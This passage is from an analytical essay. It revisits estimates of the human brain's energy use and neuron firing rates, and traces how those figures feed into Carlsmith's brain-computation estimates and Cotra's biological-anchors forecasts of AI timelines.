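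Georgiev and colleagues' treatment of synapses also lowers the energy per spike. They estimate that a neuron releases 1,875 vesicles each time it fires, but they count the postsynaptic energy use of only 578, the number of excitatory inputs they think a neuron needs to fire. In a network whose neurons mostly signal to one another, the average neuron must receive as many vesicles as it releases. They suggest that many of the targets may lie outside the cortex, but that would only move part of the energy use elsewhere in the brain. Counting all 1,875 raises the energy per spike from 3.6 × 10⁸ to 5.4 × 10⁸ ATP. If half the energy also goes to housekeeping, the budget allows about 2.6 spikes per second.

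By contrast, they lowered the estimate by keeping the squid factor of four, which Howarth and colleagues had replaced eight years earlier. Using 1.24 instead brings the rate in the corrected calculation back up to about 3.4 spikes per second. An estimate of around 3 is therefore easier to defend than 9.6, although it still assumes the heavy myelination and mostly rodent-sized neurons.

Georgiev and colleagues also estimate the brain's capacity by dividing the 3.7 watts available for spikes by the minimum energy released by erasing one bit of information, which gives 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second. This figure does not depend on the firing rate. It would describe what the cortex does only if neurons computed at the thermodynamic minimum, through the movements of single protons inside ion channels. Georgiev and colleagues propose such a mechanism, but their energy calculation does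 not test it.

### What do recordings show?

Georgiev and colleagues compare their result with spontaneous firing rates in awake animals. The averages are 12.87 spikes per second in the visual cortex of rhesus monkeys, 3.28 in rats and 1.88 in mice. Neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes averaged 2.9 while the animals stood still and 8.2 while they ran. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a human brain might reach 9.6 spikes per second during a complex task that draws on several senses.

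The rodent recordings provide a check on their method. They list the energy use per cortical neuron for mice and rats. By their estimates of the energy needed for spikes and resting potentials, this would allow about 10 spikes per second in mice and 19 in rats, both more than five times the spontaneous rates they cite. These figures could still be upper limits, but the gap suggests that the method gives a poor estimate of how often neurons normally fire.

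The recordings are also biased towards active cells, which an electrode picks up most easily, so they may miss neurons that seldom fire. Carlsmith cites Shoham and colleagues (2005), who discuss an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be effectively silent. Lennie and his co-workers had measured an average of 3 spikes per second in 230 neurons from the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques, but he thought spontaneously active cells were probably much overrepresented in such samples. If nine neurons in ten were silent and the recordings had missed all of them, the average across all neurons would fall to 0.3 spikes per second, and the 12.87 in awake monkeys would fall to about 1.3.

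Recordings therefore fit an average firing rate near 1 Hz at least as well as one near 10 Hz. They do not confirm 0.16 Hz, because the size of the bias is uncertain and probably varies between brain regions and cell types.

### From rodents to humans

The case for a very low human firing rate depends largely on how Lennie scaled up rodent figures for the energy used by spikes and resting potentials. With the unscaled figures, and his own figures for total energy, the pump's share and the number of neurons, the energy budget would support about 1.5 spikes per second, nearly ten times his result. AI Impacts says it is "not particularly confident" in the scaling, but still considers average rates much above one per second unlikely. It argues that if almost all of the brain's energy went to signalling, Lennie's estimate would be too low by a factor of only 8, which would put the rate at about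 1.3. But this argument uses Lennie's scaled figure for energy per spike, so it does not account for an error in the scaling.

AI Impacts also calculates from Lennie's figures that about 23% of energy goes to spiking, compares this with Attwell and Laughlin's 47%, and attributes the difference to species and scaling. But the 47% covers action potentials alone, as a share of signalling energy, while the 23% includes synapses and is a share of the pump's energy. Lennie's own figure, as a share of all energy, is 13%. On Lennie's definition, Attwell and Laughlin's figure would be about 65%, assuming that housekeeping takes a quarter of the total. The gap is therefore larger than in AI Impacts' comparison.

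Measurements across species give some support to the scaling. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined published rates of glucose use with her group's counts of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons in the brain varied 1,213-fold across these species, but average glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. Larger neurons did not use measurably more energy. The spread is somewhat wider in the cortex alone, where Georgiev and colleagues, using her data, list about 290 picowatts per neuron for mice, 480 for rats and 270 for humans.

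A human cortical neuron thus has roughly the same energy supply as a mouse's, or a little over half of a rat's. The firing rate this supply can support depends on the neuron's size. Herculano-Houzel uses tissue volume per neuron as a measure of average neuron size, including branches. Her cortical figures give about 79,000 neurons per milligram in mice, 40,000 in rats and 26,000 in humans. By that measure, human neurons are about three times as large as mouse neurons and 1.6 times as large as rat neurons. A larger neuron needs more energy to maintain its resting potential and to fire each spike, so it must fire less often on the same supply.

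The neuron reconstructions that Georgiev and colleagues analysed also suggest that rodent dimensions understate the energy a human spike needs. Only 6 of the 749 cells were human, and they came from just two layers of the cortex. These six had about 17 millimetres of dendrite each, roughly twice the average used in the energy calculation. The axon lengths in the analysis all came from mice.

Human cortical neurons therefore probably fire less often on average than rodent ones. How much less is uncertain, because Herculano-Houzel measured the total energy per neuron, not how it divides between spikes, resting potentials and housekeeping. With the corrections above, Lennie's approach gives about 0.2 to 1.5 spikes per second, and Georgiev and colleagues' approach gives about 3. Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 is reasonable, but an average of 2 or 3 would not conflict with the energy supply as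 clearly as Lennie's figures suggest.

### A cross-check based on synaptic energy

It is also possible to estimate synaptic events directly from the brain's energy supply, without a firing rate or a count of synapses. None of the papers above makes this calculation, which combines their figures with the rodent budgets. The brain uses about 20 watts. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per ATP, that corresponds to 2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second. If synapses take 44% of it, as in the 2012 cortical budget with housekeeping included, and each vesicle release uses 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP:

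2 × 10²⁰ × 0.44 ÷ (1.64 × 10⁵) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ releases per second

The cross-check's estimate of transmitter releases per second lies within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, but he counts every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether or not it releases transmitter. If a quarter to a half of arriving spikes cause a release, the cross-check implies 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ arrivals per second, which is at or just above the top of his range.

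Several of the inputs probably make the answer too high. The 20 watts is the heat from burning the brain's glucose, and cells capture less than half of that energy in ATP. Herculano-Houzel's figure of 468 micromoles of glucose per minute for the human brain yields about 1.5 × 10²⁰ ATP per second, at 32 ATP per glucose molecule. The 44% applies to rodent cortex, and synapses use a smaller share of the energy in the cerebellum and very little in white matter. The energy per release is also a rodent figure, and it omits the energy used to keep vesicles acidic.

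A more serious weakness is that the 44% already assumes a firing rate, because Howarth and colleagues calculated it for neurons that fire 4 times a second. At lower rates, synapses use a smaller share of the energy. In Lennie's budget for the human cortex, synapses use only about 8%, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹³ releases per second. Applying 44% to the same cortex gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴, about five times as many.

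## How much do AI timelines depend on the brain's energy use?

The brain's energy use affects AI forecasts partly through firing rates, which Carlsmith multiplied by the number of synapses to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. He also used energy more directly, to calculate an upper bound on the computing power that would match a human brain.

### The upper bound from total power

Landauer's principle gives the least heat that a computer, or a brain, can release when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Carlsmith divided the brain's power by this figure:

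20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

The calculation uses the brain's total power, so the result doesn't depend on whether action potentials take 47% or 21% of signalling energy. Leaving out housekeeping energy would lower the result by a quarter to two-fifths. Counting only the 13% of energy that Lennie assigned to spikes would still give a limit of about 9 × 10²⁰.

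The brain's ATP use gives another upper bound, since 20 watts corresponds to at most 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he would bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The figure of 10 is his judgement, not a measurement, and the true number is probably much higher. In the rodent budget, releasing one vesicle uses 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP, about 16,000 times Christiano's figure.

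### Why bit erasures are not FLOPs

When an ordinary computer does arithmetic, it combines two *n*-bit numbers into one, erasing at least *n* bits unless it saves the inputs. With 8-bit numbers, 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second would allow at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Digital multipliers also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 8*n*² in the most efficient design Carlsmith cites, or 512 for an 8-bit multiplication. That lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

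These conversions assume that the brain works like a digital computer. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which works poorly if the old bridge is made of steel. In principle, a computer can perform any computation without erasing bits, by using operations that preserve enough information to recover the input. Christiano gives the hypothetical example of proteins that multiply large matrices reversibly. They could do a great deal of useful computation without releasing the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits.

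Carlsmith therefore needed another reason to think that matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased. Some experts argued that useful algorithms discard information. For example, a person who sees a flying rock reduces the light from it to a decision to dodge left or right. Carlsmith gave more weight to arguments about the brain's hardware. A computer that avoids Landauer's limit must also waste almost no energy in other ways, and neurons waste a lot. A cortical spike releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, and the physicist David Wolpert described it as complicated machinery for sending a single bit.

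In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, Kaplan, a physicist, said that neurons rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy, and that the large signals they use to overcome noise produce waste heat. He thought the brain's true computation was so far below the Landauer figure that using that figure as an upper limit was like using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

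There are possible exceptions. Carlsmith cites research finding that cells assemble proteins at only about ten times the Landauer minimum. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computation. Carlsmith still thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he acknowledged that his strongest reasons did not depend directly on Landauer's principle.

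### Does energy use track computation?

Carlsmith also tried to use energy to estimate how much computation learning requires. Citing Lennie, he assigned 28% of the cortex's energy to maintaining neurons' resting potentials, 13% to reversing the ion movements caused by spikes and 13% to spiking itself. That leaves less than half for learning and everything else, so he reasoned, "very naively", that including learning should less than double the FLOP/s needed for ordinary signalling.

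The two 13% items appear to be the same energy counted twice, since Lennie's total for everything associated with spikes is 13%. Without the duplicate, 59% remains and the multiplier could reach 2.4. This correction matters less than the assumption that computation is proportional to energy. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse for learning, a much wider range than the energy argument implies.

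Estimates of the brain's computing power based on the retina vary widely depending on whether computation is assumed to scale with energy use or with the number of synapses. One neural network that predicts the retina's output implies about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole retina. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, so scaling by energy gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. The brain has 10⁵ to 10⁶ times as many synapses as the retina, so scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

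A brain process's energy use can overstate or understate the computation needed to match it. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes many spikes, while a computer needs only one FLOP. Conversely, a chemical process that uses little energy may take many FLOPs to simulate. In Lennie's budget, maintaining neurons' resting potentials uses about twice as much energy as everything associated with spikes, but that does not mean it does twice as much computing.

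### Is the brain near its physical limits?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficient computing. If so, little hardware improvement would remain possible once an AI matched the brain, leaving less room for a sudden jump to much greater ability. Cannell also considers this an argument for short timelines, because it implies that the brain cannot perform many more FLOP/s than current graphics chips.

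The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. The rodent budget gives a similar figure if one vesicle release counts as one bit. Each release uses 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP at 25 kT each, or about six million times the Landauer minimum. Cannell rejects that comparison. According to a passage quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he regards a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies and adds, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and he argues that wiring dominates energy use anyway.

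If each release did the work of an 8-bit digital multiplication, which requires 512 bit erasures, the gap would shrink to about 12,000. Cannell also argues that erasing a bit reliably takes much more energy than the minimum. His critic puts this factor at about 50 and disputes the evidence for it. Including that factor would reduce the gap to roughly 200. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a synapse computes and how reliably, which measurements of ATP use cannot settle.

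Another objection is that Cannell does not explain why a synapse needs to move thousands of molecules and ions to send one signal. Kaplan's point about noise partly explains this, but does not show that evolution found the smallest number that would work. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware efficiency was the right starting point, and began instead with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

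### From the brain's FLOP/s to training computation

Carlsmith gave his most detailed probabilities for a brain model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. He thought there was a 15% chance that running it would take less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, a 30% chance that it would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and a 30% chance that it would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, which leaves about 25% for higher figures. His median was around 10¹⁵. Lennie's work especially affects the low end. Carlsmith said he would not be very surprised if neurons fired less than 0.1 times a second on average, which would help bring the total below 10¹³.

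These figures describe the computing power needed to run a system. Training one takes far more, because the system must run many times as it learns. Carlsmith explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a 2020 summary of his work, that this link between running and training was the main reason Open Philanthropy was interested in the brain.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She started from Carlsmith's median and raised it about tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", to allow for AI designs less efficient than the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second.

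Cotra then used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation training would take. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, based on the computation a brain performs while a person grows up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

That was only about ten times the training computation of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, and Cotra reduced the probability she gave to such low requirements. She gave a combined weight of 65% to three neural-network anchors. For these, she multiplied the FLOP per subjective second by the number of training examples and by the "horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether the model has done well. Horizons range from seconds to years, and lengthening one from a second to a day multiplies the training computation by 86,400.

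The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra calculated it by multiplying about 10²¹ nematode worms by 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm and 10¹⁶ seconds. Human firing rates don't affect this figure. The genome anchor uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many parameters a model needs.

Cotra's median date for affordable training was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 survey found that her report was the second most cited basis for people's AI timelines, after their own "inside view". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that few people had probably read the report in full, because it runs to more than 200 pages.

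### How much would a cheaper spike change the forecast?

Neither Carlsmith nor Cotra calculated how the revised energy budget would affect the forecast, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 2012 budget lowers the energy per spike from 7.1 × 10⁸ to 4.5 × 10⁸ ATP, so the same energy supply allows 1.6 times as many spikes. If FLOP/s rise in proportion, a brain-like model needs 1.6 times as much computing power, which moves the forecast later.

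For the lifetime anchor, training computation also rises 1.6-fold. It rises more for the neural-network anchors, because larger models need more training data. If data requirements grow in proportion to model size, training computation grows with the square of model size, so it rises about 2.5-fold.

The delay depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper and budgets grow. Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the growth Cotra expected in training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, at about 3.6-fold a year. Once spending stopped rising, growth would slow to about 1.7-fold a year if chip prices and the computation needed each halved every two and a half years, which is close to her assumptions.

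The table shows the resulting delays. The lower figure in each range applies if training computation rises in proportion to FLOP/s, and the higher figure if it rises with the square of FLOP/s.

| Change in the brain estimate | Factor | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squid factor replaced by 1.24 | 1.6 | 4 to 9 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Firing rate of 3 per second instead of 0.2 | 15 | 2 to 4 years | 5 to 10 years |
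| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹³ | 10,000 | 7 to 14 years | 17 to 33 years |

Correcting the energy per spike moves the forecast by less than two years, while Cotra's results span 64 years. The wider uncertainty about firing rates could matter more, and assumptions about how much detail a brain model needs could matter even more.

Even these delays are probably too long. In Lennie's human budget, where synapses use a larger share of the energy, the same correction raises the firing rate only 1.4-fold. Some of the computation doesn't depend on firing rates, because many models update every neuron at fixed time steps. For 10¹¹ neurons and one-millisecond steps, the simplest integrate-and-fire models, which add up inputs until they reach a threshold, need about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Models that simulate ion currents in more detail can need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If half of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimate went to updating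 neurons at fixed steps and half to spikes through synapses, 1.6 times as many spikes would raise the total only to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to the whole method. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and not simply by making an existing design more efficient. Yudkowsky thought that if existing AI methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. On this view, a more accurate energy budget would not help, because the amount of computation the brain performs is a poor guide to how much a different design would need.

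Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He replied to sceptics in a post titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor fits this reading well, because Cotra treated it as an upper bound and thought the true requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. Such a bound remains valid if AI arrives early, but it helps little in choosing between 2030 and 2050. Karnofsky's reply therefore answers the charge that the anchors are imprecise better than it answers Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates.

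Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines, although no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. Progress came instead from more computing power and better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, but the algorithms improved much faster than she expected.

### Do current forecasts still use the brain?

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The following year Tom Davidson published a version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. The forecasts of spending and chip prices had been close, but better algorithms had made training about three times as efficient each year, instead of the expected 1.3 times. With the new data, Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030.

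Cotra wrote that she spent the least time on this part of the forecast. Her main source was a study which found that the computation an image classifier needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Later work found faster progress on harder tasks. Over one year, the resulting error changes effective computing power by a factor of 2.3, nearly as much as the squid correction changes training computation in the steepest case above.

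This family of models still uses estimates of the brain's computation. Alexander reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes Cotra's forecast. Other forecasters now work from the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The research organisation METR tracks this measure, and the AI Futures team has guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Setting that threshold does not require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

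Errors in such an estimate now matter less to the forecasts that still use it, because progress is faster. Epoch AI's data imply that effective training computation grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the squid correction delays the forecast by only two to five months.
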